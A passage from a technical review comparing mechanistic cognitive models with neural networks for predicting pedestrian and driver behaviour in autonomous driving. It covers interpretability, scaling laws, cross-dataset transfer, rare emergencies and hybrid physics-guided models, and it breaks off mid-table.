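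Jost and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, which found that attention weights often do not match other measures of importance. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that whether attention weights explain a decision depends on what one means by an explanation, since they can provide one plausible account without it being the only one. A plausible account may be enough for an engineer looking for ideas, but an investigator needs the true account of a particular decision, which attention weights alone cannot provide.

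### Features inside the network

Other researchers look at a network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) trained simple classifiers to read a road user's speed, acceleration, direction and type from the hidden states of three motion Transformers. For one network trained on Waymo recordings, the classifier identified the speed category correctly 94.5% of the time.

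To show that the network uses this information, the researchers changed it. They subtracted the hidden states of slow road users from those of fast ones, extracted the main direction of the difference, and added a multiple of it to the hidden states during a forecast. They refined the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state with a few active features. A setting of −50 lowered the forecast speed by roughly 50%. When they artificially slowed the future movement in recordings by half, this correction cut the error from 3.27 to 1.17 m.

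This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it has limits. When Taş and Wagner trained the same network on Argoverse 2, with equally long tracks, the classifier's accuracy fell to 75%, and a straight line explained only 28% of the variation in the response to the control, compared with 97% on Waymo's recordings. The direction for higher speed also lies only 11° from the direction that leads from "pedestrian" to "vehicle", so an engineer who speeds up the pedestrian at the kerb also shifts them toward "vehicle" in the network. Speed is one of the network's inputs, and Taş and Wagner did not look for a critical gap or an expectation about the driver, which would explain more about why a pedestrian crosses.

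Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied sparse autoencoders to networks that plan a car's own path. They edited camera images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and found features that responded. When they increased those features' activations directly, braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between the effects of editing the images and increasing the activations was 0.17. The features also sorted scenes into left turns, right turns and driving straight with 98% accuracy, but this task is easier because the planner receives its route as an input.

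In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) used the technique to look for faults. In one planner, features that respond to a car ahead also influenced its score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because there is often a stopped car ahead at red lights. Another planner did not use its rear camera. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that heat maps of the camera image can be misleading, because a feature may represent lighting or weather and have no particular location in the image. Still, neither finding about the planners required a complete explanation of the network, and an engineer can act on both.

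### When a clear mechanism misleads

Mechanistic models can also be hard to interpret. In the Commotions model, a pedestrian may wait because the car seems closer than it is, because they expect the driver to keep going, or because the advantage of crossing has not yet built up enough. Each step is an equation, but nobody can work through thousands of noisy steps in their head. To find the cause, researchers rerun the model with parts switched off, as they also do with neural networks.

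Different parameter values can also fit the same data, a problem known as poor identifiability. In the simple drift diffusion model, the share of people who cross depends only on the product of drift and threshold. A drift of 0.74 with a threshold of 0.87 therefore predicts the same share, a little under 80%, as a drift of 0.37 with a threshold of 1.74. The first pair describes someone with strong evidence and little caution, and the second someone with weak evidence and a lot of caution. A researcher who records only whether people cross cannot distinguish the two cases.

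The two versions then predict different effects for the same change. If a flash of the headlights adds 0.4 to the drift, 88% cross in the first version and 94% in the second, so the first predicts twice as many people still waiting. Response times distinguish the versions here, because the first predicts an average of 1.2 s and the second 3.2 s. But most traffic recordings do not show when a person began to decide, and models with more parameters have more parameter combinations that are hard to tell apart. Pekkanen and colleagues had response times and still found parameters that were nearly interchangeable.

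A mechanism can also be clear but wrong. The standard drift diffusion model is easy to follow, but it predicts the opposite of the observed effect of a longer gap on drivers' response times. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, and a transparent model guarantees only the first.

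### Is the trade-off inevitable?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of a few meaningful variables. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. Interpretability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, but understanding the results helped the team correct the data and substantially improve the predictions.

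She also objects to explanations added to a network afterwards. An explanation that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the network 90% of the time, nobody knows whether a particular case is among the other 10%.

Some replies accept part of this. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines the trade-off as arising only when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones, so whether it exists has to be tested for each task. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, though by a limited margin. It also describes a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off, which supports Rudin, but also no evidence that interpretable models are inherently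 easier to explain, which counts against her. Interpretability may also increase training time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for the simplest structure take significantly longer to train.

Predicting who goes first in traffic fits Rudin's argument well. Zhang and colleagues' interpretable logistic regression was practically as accurate as their neural network when using only inputs that a vehicle could realistically estimate. Forecasting whole paths is different, since the best recent network has less than half the error of a constant-velocity model on the ETH and UCY recordings. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, and a street full of people, lanes and parked cars resembles an image more than a short list of variables.

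Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. By this rule, a developer would struggle to justify a network that only predicts whether a pedestrian will cross in front of a single car. A network that forecasts everyone's path through a busy junction is much easier to justify, because the cognitive models that best explain crossing decisions cannot yet handle such a scene.

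## How much data does each kind need, and what happens in rare, dangerous situations?

Neural networks that forecast the movements of all road users at a junction learn from hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes, while most cognitive models were fitted to data from a few dozen people. This difference matters most for emergencies, which ordinary recordings rarely contain but researchers can safely stage for a few dozen people in a driving simulator.

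### Parameters and examples

The table compares some of the models from earlier sections with the largest network that Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025).

| Model | Parameters | Data behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 6 | One drive of 4 to 7 minutes |
| Left-turn model with closing thresholds | 8 | 1,878 turns by 16 drivers |
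| Pedestrian model of Pekkanen and colleagues | 8 | 20 people pressing a button |
| QCNet | 7.6 million | About 200,000 scenes of 11 s |
| Largest network in the Waymo study | 118 million | Up to 541 million examples |

The left-turn model had about 235 decisions for each parameter, while QCNet has 38 parameters for each training scene. This comparison exaggerates the gap because a scene contains far more numbers than a decision does. Six seconds of movement, recorded ten times per second, gives 60 positions for one road user, and QCNet also learns to forecast the other road users in the scene. But successive positions are nearly redundant, and a scene in which everyone drives straight on adds little new information.

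The cognitive models also appear to need less data and fewer parameters than they do. Their equations include findings from decades of other psychology experiments, including that people accumulate evidence, so researchers did not have to discover this from 1,878 left turns. The parameter count rises quickly when researchers stop using a single rule for every case, as in the 105-parameter model by Theisen and colleagues. The eight-parameter model also describes only one decision by one person, whereas QCNet forecasts the path of everyone at a junction.

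### What more data bought

Baniodeh and colleagues measured how much a network improves with more data and computing power. They used 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's own drivers, while the training scenes in Argoverse 2 total about 610 hours. They cut the driving into 541 million examples, each with 5 s of history and 11 s of future, and trained 84 networks with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters. Like MotionLM, the networks predict movement as a sequence of tokens.

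They describe the loss on new examples with a formula borrowed from work on language models:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training examples. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network size and unlimited data, because the inputs never fully determine what people will do. With a fixed computing budget, a larger network must be trained on fewer examples, so each budget has a best combination of the two. As the budget $C$ grew, the best network size grew as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of examples as $C^{0.44}$. With ten times the budget, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

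The best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model trained with the same amount of compute, so driving needs many more examples per parameter. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving data shows ordinary traffic, and a network has to see a great deal of it before it has seen enough of the less common behaviours.

Larger training budgets lowered the loss and the displacement errors. They also reduced failures in closed-loop tests, where the networks drove a simulated car for 30 s among other road users, some replayed from recordings and some controlled by learned models. Earlier studies had found that a lower open-loop error often did not make a network drive better. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared networks of different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale.

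But the improvement was slowing. A curve that levels off at a constant fitted the losses much better than one that keeps falling towards zero, so the networks may be approaching the limit of what anyone can predict from these inputs. The researchers list other possible causes, including the overlap between many of their examples, which start only 1.5 s apart in the same 30 s clip, and the networks' use of a simplified description of the scene without the camera images.

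The closed-loop result is also weaker evidence about safety than it seems. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled significantly farther or less far than the human driver had. A network could therefore fail substantially less often just by matching the pace of human driving, without handling emergencies any better.

### From one dataset to another

A test set usually has the same sensors, map format, cities and scene-selection rules as the training set. Yao and colleagues removed that advantage by training networks on Argoverse 2 and testing them on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and vice versa. They first converted both datasets to a common format, with 5 s of history, a 4.1 s forecast, one road user to forecast per scene, and a map containing only lane centres and crosswalks.

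They compared three networks. QCNet (7.6 million parameters) and Forecast-MAE (1.9 million) take in tracks and lanes as sequences of points. The researchers' own network, EP, short for "Everything Polynomial", has about 345,000 parameters and takes in and produces smooth curves. It describes five seconds of a road user's movement by six control points $\omega_n$:

$$p(s)=\sum_{n=0}^{5}\omega_n\binom{5}{n}s^n(1-s)^{5-n}$$

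Here $s$ runs from 0 at the start of the history to 1 at the end. Six points replace 50 recorded positions, so if sensor errors make a pedestrian at the kerb seem to jitter by a few centimetres, the curve smooths out most of the jitter. This makes it harder for the network to learn the noise of a particular sensor, and the network cannot forecast a zigzag. The curve constrains only the shape of a path, which is a weaker restriction than the physical equations some researchers build into their networks.

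The table gives the minFDE in metres for six trajectories. The EP version shown here learns to forecast every road user in a scene, as QCNet does.

| Network | Trained on Argoverse 2, tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained on Argoverse 2, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.79 | 1.54 | 0.83 | 1.37 |
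| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 1.21 |

Of the networks trained on Argoverse 2, the smallest, EP, lost the least accuracy on Waymo's recordings. Its error rose by 25%, compared with 45% for QCNet and 94% for Forecast-MAE. When each network made a single forecast, EP had the lowest error on Waymo. Its average displacement error fell slightly, from 1.16 m on Argoverse 2 to 1.14 m on Waymo, while QCNet's rose from 0.90 to 1.32 m. QCNet stayed slightly ahead on Waymo when the score counted the best of six forecasts, and EP's minFDE on Argoverse 2 was 32% higher than QCNet's.

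An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024), tested whether EP's advantage came from its small size by shrinking the other two networks to 313,000 and 413,000 parameters. EP still transferred better, and on the unfamiliar recordings it also beat the shrunken QCNet on the best of six forecasts. The curves therefore seem to matter more than the parameter count. Learning to forecast everyone in the scene helped too, cutting the rise in QCNet's single-forecast final error from 72% to 46%.

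Artificially adding training data could make a model worse on recordings from another source. When the researchers mirrored the Argoverse scenes, so that every left turn also appeared as a right turn, another version of EP improved on Argoverse 2 but got worse on Waymo's recordings.

### Why the larger dataset transferred worse

The Waymo set has 472,235 usable training scenes, more than twice as many as Argoverse 2, so Yao and colleagues expected networks trained on it to transfer better. The extra scenes did help EP when it was tested on Waymo data, where it matched QCNet on single forecasts, though its minFDE was 15% higher. But when the Waymo-trained networks were tested on Argoverse 2, EP's average error for single forecasts rose by 78% and QCNet's minFDE rose by 74%. In transfer from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, EP's error had not risen and QCNet's minFDE had risen by 45%.

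Forecast-MAE was a partial exception. Its minFDE rose by 65% instead of 94%, but its average error for single forecasts rose by about as much as before. Yao and colleagues had to limit QCNet to 80 map elements per scene to fit the Waymo data into memory, which may explain some of its poor transfer. EP had the lowest error on the unfamiliar data, though its minFDE was only about 2 cm lower than QCNet's.

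One explanation Yao and colleagues offer is that lengthening the history made the Waymo task easier. Waymo selected its scenes for interesting behaviour in the 8 s after a history of only 1.1 s. When the history was lengthened to 5 s, much of that behaviour became part of the network's input, so the network no longer had to forecast, for example, a pedestrian's hesitation 3 s into a recording. To check this, they divided the distance each road user travelled by the distance they would have travelled at constant velocity. A pedestrian who keeps walking at 1.4 m/s for 4.1 s covers 5.7 m and scores 1, while one who stops after a second scores 0.24. Scores varied less with the longer history, so the converted task was easier. A network trained on easy forecasts may do badly on harder ones.

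The other explanation is that positions are noisier in Argoverse 2 than in Waymo. A network trained on Argoverse 2 has learned to cope with noise and is then tested on cleaner data, whereas a network trained on Waymo is tested on noise it has never seen. Yao and colleagues did not test either explanation in a controlled experiment and leave the question open.

These results come from the team that designed EP, at a car parts supplier, so another group should repeat them. The finding that all three networks transferred badly from the larger dataset is more convincing because it contradicted the team's expectation. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026), a doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, concludes that the usual tests on familiar data may not show how well a model generalizes.

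### Why near-crashes are scarce, and why averages hide them

Even a dataset that covers many cities contains very few dangerous moments, because drivers slow down early, pedestrians wait, and most conflicts end before anyone has to brake hard. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Waymo study that identified 11 kinds of rare event in 6.4 million miles of driving, including a flock of birds crossing the road and a motorcycle out of control. All 11 kinds together made up 0.03% of the data. At that rate, 200,000 randomly chosen scenes would contain about 60 such events, or an average of five or six of each kind.

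Public datasets are not random samples, because their makers look for scenes with a lot of interaction. But they can only find scenes that someone recorded. Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) observe in *LongComp* that automatic searches find near-critical scenes, while truly critical ones are missing from the recordings.

The few dangerous scenes in a dataset also hardly affect the average error. Suppose that 10,000 pedestrians stand at the kerb with a car 2 s away, and three of them step out. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, those three are 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2 m from the kerb after one, two and three seconds, so a network that always predicts waiting is wrong about them by 2.8 m on average. Its average error over all 10,000 is only 3 × 2.8 m / 10,000 ≈ 0.8 mm. Two entries on the Argoverse 2 benchmark differ by 6 mm, several times more, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would not notice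 that the network misses every pedestrian who steps out.

Xiong and colleagues argue that networks trained to minimize average displacement error learn the most common behaviour and smooth over the dangerous cases, which can hide a real risk of collision. They trained a network to find hazardous scenes in large sets of recordings, using risk values computed from speed, distance and kinetic energy as the training signal. On one set of recordings, it ranked a hazardous scene above an ordinary one about 79% of the time. This reduces the amount of footage that people must inspect, but any dangerous scenes the search misses further reduce an already small number of examples.

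Developers could also give dangerous scenes more weight in training. But a network trained on the same five motorcycle crashes a thousand times may memorize them without learning how riders fall in general. Engineers can generate dangerous scenes too, but those scenes include no record of how a real person reacted.

### Unfamiliar combinations

Because real emergencies are missing from the data, researchers often simulate the problem by holding some ordinary scenes out of training. Stoler and colleagues mention earlier studies that split scenes by road layout, safety relevance, or statistical similarity. A network typically does worse on the held-out scenes, but these differ from the training scenes in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the worse performance.

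LongComp describes each case by two separate contexts, the road user's own situation (such as speed, lane and distance to the nearest crosswalk) and the people nearby (including how fast they are closing in). A small network compresses each description to 16 numbers, and a clustering program sorts the results into 11 groups. One group might contain pedestrians standing near a crosswalk, and another pedestrians with a fast car approaching from the left.

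Stoler and colleagues then withheld the groups where a Kalman filter's forecasts had the largest errors. In the easier, "closed-world" test, the training data included both contexts but never together. For example, it might include people standing at a crosswalk and people with a fast car approaching, but nobody at a crosswalk with a fast car approaching. In the harder, "open-world" test, at least one of the two contexts was absent from the training data.

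Both tests used a version of MTR, a well-known Transformer predictor, with 2.5 million parameters, trained on recordings from the Waymo dataset. Averaged over three error measures, errors on the unseen cases were 5.0% higher in the closed-world test and 14.7% higher in the open-world test. Judged by the Kalman filter, the unseen cases were about 20% harder in both tests, so the larger increase in the open-world test is probably due to unfamiliarity. Some of each increase may still reflect harder scenes. Final error rose more than average error, by 19% in the open-world test.

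To reduce these gaps, the researchers inserted 36 small networks in three layers, with another network that sets how much each one contributes in each case. They hoped this would let the predictor combine skills it had already learned in new ways. They also trained it to estimate how difficult each case is. Together, the changes added fewer than 100,000 parameters and cut the gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%.

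These figures compare the improved network's errors on unfamiliar cases with the original network's errors on familiar ones. The improved network also did better on familiar cases, by 4.0% and 1.2%. Its own error was about 7% higher on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones in the closed-world test, compared with 5.0% for the original network, and about 13% higher in the open-world test. The method therefore made the network more accurate overall, but it narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases only slightly in the open-world test and not at all in the closed-world test.

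### A model of drivers in emergencies

A mechanistic model does not need thousands of recorded emergencies if its parameters describe how people see, decide and move. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) built such a model at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that living things act to avoid surprise, by seeking the observations they expect and prefer. A driver expects and prefers to keep moving, stay in lane and not crash.

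The simulated driver repeats five steps every 0.2 s:

- **See.** The driver perceives another vehicle through the size of its image and how fast that image grows, and cannot detect growth below 0.00215 radians per second. For a car 1.72 m wide, this means that a driver 22 m behind notices a speed difference of about 0.6 m/s, while a driver 50 m behind notices nothing until the difference reaches about 3 m/s.
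- **Predict.** The driver imagines 75 possible futures for the other vehicle. At first, they mostly follow the rules of the road, so an oncoming car stays in its lane. Once the other driver breaks a rule, the simulated driver stops trusting the rules and considers anything that is physically possible.
- **Compare.** The driver works out how far the present plan falls short of the best possible outcome. This shortfall is the surprise $\epsilon_t$, and it accumulates as $E_t=E_{t-1}+\lambda\epsilon_t$.
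- **Plan.** When $E_t$ reaches 1, the driver looks for a new plan. The search tries 100 candidates, keeps the ten best, generates new ones like them and repeats this ten times, so it can miss the best solution. Until then, the driver extends the old plan.
- **Act.** The driver carries out the first 0.2 s of the plan. Switching between the accelerator and the brake takes 0.2 s.

If surprise adds 0.25 to the total at each step, the driver looks for a new plan after four steps, or 0.8 s. In a more urgent conflict that adds 0.5 per step, the driver does so after 0.4 s. The modeled driver therefore reacts faster in more urgent situations, as people do, without a fixed reaction time.

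To choose among plans, the driver looks for the lowest expected free energy $G$ over the next 6 s:

$$G=\sum_{\tau}\big(-g_{\text{pragmatic}}-g_{\text{epistemic}}\big)$$

A plan's pragmatic value is higher when the driver expects it to lead to preferred observations, and its epistemic value is higher when the driver expects it to reveal something useful. Driving at $\Delta v$ below the desired speed carries a penalty of $\Delta v^2/(2\times0.5^2)$ at each step, and driving on a lane boundary or in the opposite lane carries a penalty of 1,000. For a driver who wants to travel at 10 m/s, stopping completely therefore adds a penalty of 200 per step, which is less than the penalty for leaving the lane. For a driver who wants to travel at 25 m/s, it adds 1,250 per step, which is more. This helps explain why the simulated driver tends to brake at low speeds and swerve at high ones, although harsh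 braking and steering are also penalized.

### What the researchers tuned and what they tested

The model has 26 main parameters. Schumann and colleagues took 12 of them from earlier work and set one by reasoning. They adjusted the other 13 by hand until the model behaved like people in two kinds of emergency, then kept the same values for a third kind.

| Emergency | Human data | Use |
|---|---|---|
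| The car ahead brakes hard | A pooled analysis of brake response times, and braking strength in real driving recordings | Tuning |
| An oncoming car cuts into the driver's lane | A British driving simulator, 21 or 22 drivers for each of three angles | Tuning |
| A car turns right into the driver's lane without giving way | A Canadian driving simulator, 26 drivers for each of two versions | Test |

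In one simulated run with a braking car ahead, the driver took 0.6 s to see the braking, another 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 s to move a foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 s. Across many runs, response times were longer when the gap to the car ahead was larger, much as they are for people.

When an oncoming car cut across sharply, most people escaped by steering towards the opposite lane, and when it entered their lane only slightly, they steered towards the shoulder. At the angle in between, most people crashed. The simulated driver also crashed at that angle in 82% of runs, because the other car might continue or turn back, and no escape route was clearly safe until too late. With ten times as many candidate plans, it still crashed in 52% of runs. The model matched people less well on the timing of steering, and when the other car entered the lane only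 slightly, it steered at least half a second later than they did.

The Canadian test is the more important result. In the first version, the other car waited at the stop line and then pulled out. In the second, it came round the corner without stopping, which left much less time to react. Like the participants, the simulated driver avoided most collisions in the first version and often crashed in the second. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 s of theirs. It crashed slightly less often than they did in the second version, perhaps because the model cannot be distracted, whereas about one participant in ten hit the other car without reacting.

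The researchers also removed parts of the model one at a time. The simulated driver reacted sooner and avoided nearly every collision in the Canadian test when it lacked accumulating surprise, uncertainty about the other car's movement, or the expectation that others obey the rules. This makes it a worse model of people, although the same behavior would be good in a vehicle's own software. Removing the epistemic value changed almost nothing except some response times behind a braking car. Schumann and colleagues accept that without it their model would resemble an ordinary control method that plans under uncertainty. These experiments therefore support the individual mechanisms more than active inference as a theory.

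The test was also less independent than "same parameters, new scenario" suggests, because the researchers wrote the relevant traffic rule, such as staying in lane or giving way, into each scenario separately. For the Canadian test, they had to specify that the turning car should yield, and a model without such help might do worse in an emergency. The other vehicle also never reacts to the simulated driver, so the encounter is not an interaction by the definition of Markkula and colleagues. The model limits only how well drivers see movement straight ahead, so it does not realistically represent how a driver notices a pedestrian stepping out from the side.

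### Does a mechanism extrapolate better?

Those who favour mechanistic models argue that the causes of road users' behaviour stay the same when circumstances change. A driver's foot needs time to reach the brake in any emergency, whether or not anyone has recorded one like it. A neural network has only learned which movements usually follow which, so there is no particular reason to expect its predictions to be right in a situation missing from its data.

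The argument is plausible, but it holds only if the model includes the causes that matter in the new situation. The Intelligent Driver Model has clear mechanisms, yet its timid driver makes an emergency stop when another car cuts in. The original social force equation lets a pedestrian step out in front of a car 1.8 s away. Both models do well in the conditions they were made for but extrapolate badly.

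There is little direct evidence. The best result for mechanistic models is the Canadian test, where a model tuned on two kinds of emergency reproduced the outcomes of a third. Schumann and colleagues also tried ADAPT, a neural predictor from 2023, on the oncoming-car emergency and found that it matched human behaviour poorly. But they tested only one network in one scenario, and they had tuned the mechanistic model on that same scenario, which gave it an advantage. A newer network, or one trained on some emergencies, might do better.

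Other evidence counts against the claim. The Commotions model had an advantage over Trajectron++ on ordinary gap decisions but lost it on the split of unusual ones. The transfer results for EP concern smooth curves rather than causes of behaviour, and they cover ordinary traffic from another source rather than emergencies. They suggest only that restricting what a network can express may reduce its losses on unfamiliar data, and EP still had large losses when the researchers reversed the direction of transfer.

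A fair test would tune a mechanistic model and a modern neural network on the same emergencies, then score both on simulator emergencies that were in neither model's training data. The Canadian recordings could already be used for this, although 26 drivers per version would be too few to distinguish two models that perform similarly.

Mechanistic models have a firmer advantage in needing less emergency data. They still need some, because the active inference model fits human behavior much worse when its penalty for a collision changes slightly, and ordinary driving provides little information about the right value. But a few dozen volunteers in a simulator were enough to set that penalty, whereas no laboratory could stage the hundreds of thousands of emergencies needed to match the size of a neural network's usual training set.

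## Can one model combine mechanism and learning?

Mechanistic models need little data but cover only simple scenes, while neural networks can cover complex scenes but need a lot of data, so several groups combine the two. They put physical equations into a network or its training, give the network quantities from psychology as inputs, let it learn to act within human limits, or train it on data from a mechanistic model.

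### Physical equations in the loss or the network

A developer can add physics to the loss by penalizing the network for departing from a formula as well as from the recording. With the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as the formula, the loss for a predicted acceleration $\hat a$ is

$$L=(\hat a-a_{\text{recorded}})^2+\lambda(\hat a-a_{\text{IDM}})^2$$

For a driver at 20 m/s who is 30 m behind a car travelling at 15 m/s, the IDM predicts braking at 4.2 m/s². If real drivers brake at 1 m/s² there, the network learns to predict 1.3 m/s² with $\lambda=0.1$ and 2.6 m/s² with $\lambda=1$. The formula makes the network's forecasts more stable where recordings are few or noisy, but it pulls them away from real behaviour wherever the formula is wrong, and it doesn't make the trained network easier to interpret.

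Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, put the equations inside the network instead. They use the bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel:

$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=\frac{v\tan\delta}{L},\qquad \dot v=a$$

Here $\theta$ is the heading, $v$ the speed, $\delta$ the steering angle, $L$ the wheelbase and $a$ the acceleration. A small network estimates how fast the heading and speed are changing, and a numerical solver integrates these rates to get the car's motion. A car that starts at 10 m/s, turns at 0.2 radians per second and slows by 1 m/s² ends up 9.4 m ahead and 0.9 m to the side after one second. As in Trajectron++, the equations rule out sliding sideways.

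The physics constrains the model only loosely, however. The small network outputs the turning rate directly, without using steering angle or wheelbase, so the model allows a stationary car to turn on the spot. The solver's six paths are also only drafts. Attention layers compare them with the scene, and a final layer produces the forecast, which need not obey the equations. Trajectron++, by contrast, applies its equations last. An engineer can still check the speed and heading of a draft path in ordinary units, but the path doesn't show why the car turned.

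The "causal" part of the model concerns the map. The network splits its description of the map into two halves, replaces one half with random numbers, and learns to make the same forecast anyway. Zong and colleagues call the remaining half "domain-invariant", meaning that it should hold in any city. But training data from one city cannot show which features differ in another, so this invariance is an assumption.

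The model was tested zero-shot, on recordings from another source with no further training. In one test, it was trained on the Pittsburgh scenes of nuPlan, a large set of driving recordings, and forecast 6 s of movement in nuScenes. In the other, it was trained on a tenth of the Waymo scenes and forecast movement in nuPlan.

| Network | nuPlan to nuScenes, minADE (m) | Miss rate | Waymo to nuPlan, minADE (m) | Miss rate |
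|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-guided causal model | 0.897 | 39.8% | 0.720 | 31.5% |
| Wayformer | 1.036 | 46.9% | 0.745 | 31.7% |
| AutoBot | 1.197 | 46.5% | 0.851 | 34.0% |
| MTR | 1.360 | 60.0% | 0.791 | 39.4% |
| SMART, a token model | 1.812 | 69.5% | 1.614 | 49.2% |

The model beat the next best network by 0.139 m (13%) on nuScenes and by 0.025 m (3%) on nuPlan. The larger lead is based on much less evidence, because the nuScenes test set has 150 scenes and the nuPlan test set has 20,756. The miss rates of the two best networks on nuScenes correspond to about 60 and 70 missed scenes.

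The way Zong and colleagues chose their settings further weakens the first result. They compared several sizes for the "invariant" share of the map description on nuScenes, the target dataset, and kept the best, so the test was not strictly zero-shot. In that comparison, the error was 0.853 m with a share of 50%, but 0.999 m with 40% and 0.972 m with 60%, which are much closer to Wayformer's error.

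Removing the physics raised the error from 0.853 to 1.010 m, so the equations seem to contribute. The gain is in transfer to other data sources, and the second test suggests that it shrinks when the training data are more varied. Zong and colleagues report no scores on recordings from the training source, so the effect on accuracy there is unknown.

### Quantities from psychology

A network that receives raw positions has to discover for itself what matters to a pedestrian, and psychology already offers some candidates. One is looming, the growth of a car's image as it approaches. A car of width $w$ at distance $d$ covers an angle of about $w/d$. Dividing the growth rate of this angle, about $wv/d^2$, by the angle itself gives

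$$\frac{\dot\theta}{\theta}=\frac{wv/d^2}{w/d}=\frac{v}{d}=\frac{1}{\tau}$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle the car covers and $\tau$ is the TTA. The width cancels out, so a pedestrian could judge the TTA without knowing how large, how far away or how fast the car is. The ratio is 0.28 per second both for the car in the encounter at the kerb and for one 30 m away at 30 km/h. A model that receives only the ratio therefore cannot respond to speed at a given TTA, while one that receives the growth rate, like that of Tian and colleagues, can.

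Psychology can also constrain a network's output. If the network computes its score for crossing as $b+e^{u}\times\mathrm{TTA}$, the weight $e^{u}$ is positive for any $u$, so a longer gap can never lower the predicted chance of crossing. Without this rule, a few recordings of people who let a 7 s gap pass because they were talking could lead the network to predict less crossing at 7 s than at shorter gaps. The rule should help most with gaps that are rare in the recordings, but a false rule does harm. For example, a rule that response times always rise with TTA would have fit the drivers studied by Zgonnikov and colleagues but not the pedestrians studied by Theisen and colleagues.

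An engineer can vary such inputs in seconds or radians and rely on the constraint, even if the rest of the network stays opaque. Accuracy may not improve, however, because a few well-chosen quantities may leave little for a network to learn. Zhang and colleagues' network, for example, only matched logistic regression.

### Learning to cross with imperfect eyes

A modeller can specify a person's goals and limits and let a program find the best behaviour, instead of writing a decision rule. This approach is based on computational rationality, the theory that people do about as well as they can given the limits of their eyes, minds and muscles. The program usually uses reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

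Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, built such a model of a pedestrian at the kerb. Every 0.1 s the simulated pedestrian either sets off or keeps waiting. Setting off involves a delay of 0.6 s on average, followed by walking at 1.31 m/s. The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}20-0.01\,t-c/\tau & \text{after a safe crossing}\\-20 & \text{after a collision}\end{cases}$$

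and never goes above 20 or below −20. Here $t$ is the time taken and $c$ is looming aversion, the pedestrian's dislike of crossing in front of something that is closing in. The program also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step.

In the encounter at the kerb, a pedestrian who lets the car pass waits 3.6 s, or 36 steps, which reduces the reward from 20 to 13.9. With $c=10$, a pedestrian who sets off at once gets 20 − 10/3.6 = 17.2 if there is no collision. Setting off is therefore better if the risk of a collision is below about 9%. With $c$ above 22, the pedestrian waits even when there is no risk.

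The risk comes from poor eyesight. The pedestrian judges the car's distance by how far below the horizon it appears, and this angle has a random error $\sigma_v$. For a car at distance $d$ along the road and an eye height $h$ of 1.6 m, the resulting error in distance is about

$$\sigma_x=d\left(1-\frac{h}{d\,\tan\!\big(\arctan(h/d)+\sigma_v\big)}\right)$$

An angular error of 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, shifts the estimated position of a car 50 m away by 12 m and that of a car 30 m away by 5 m. A Kalman filter combines successive glances and passes its estimate and the uncertainty to the decision network.

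The network learned from up to 45,000 simulated crossings and no human data. It also received $\sigma_v$ and $c$ as inputs, so one network could represent people with sharper or poorer eyesight and more or less fear of looming cars. Once the network was trained, the researchers took the 20 people in virtual reality whose button presses Pekkanen and colleagues had also modelled, and chose the values of $\sigma_v$ and $c$ that best matched each person's crossing times.

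### What it reproduced and what it missed

The researchers looked for four patterns, and compared versions of the model with one limit, both or neither.

| What people do | Noisy vision only | Looming aversion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
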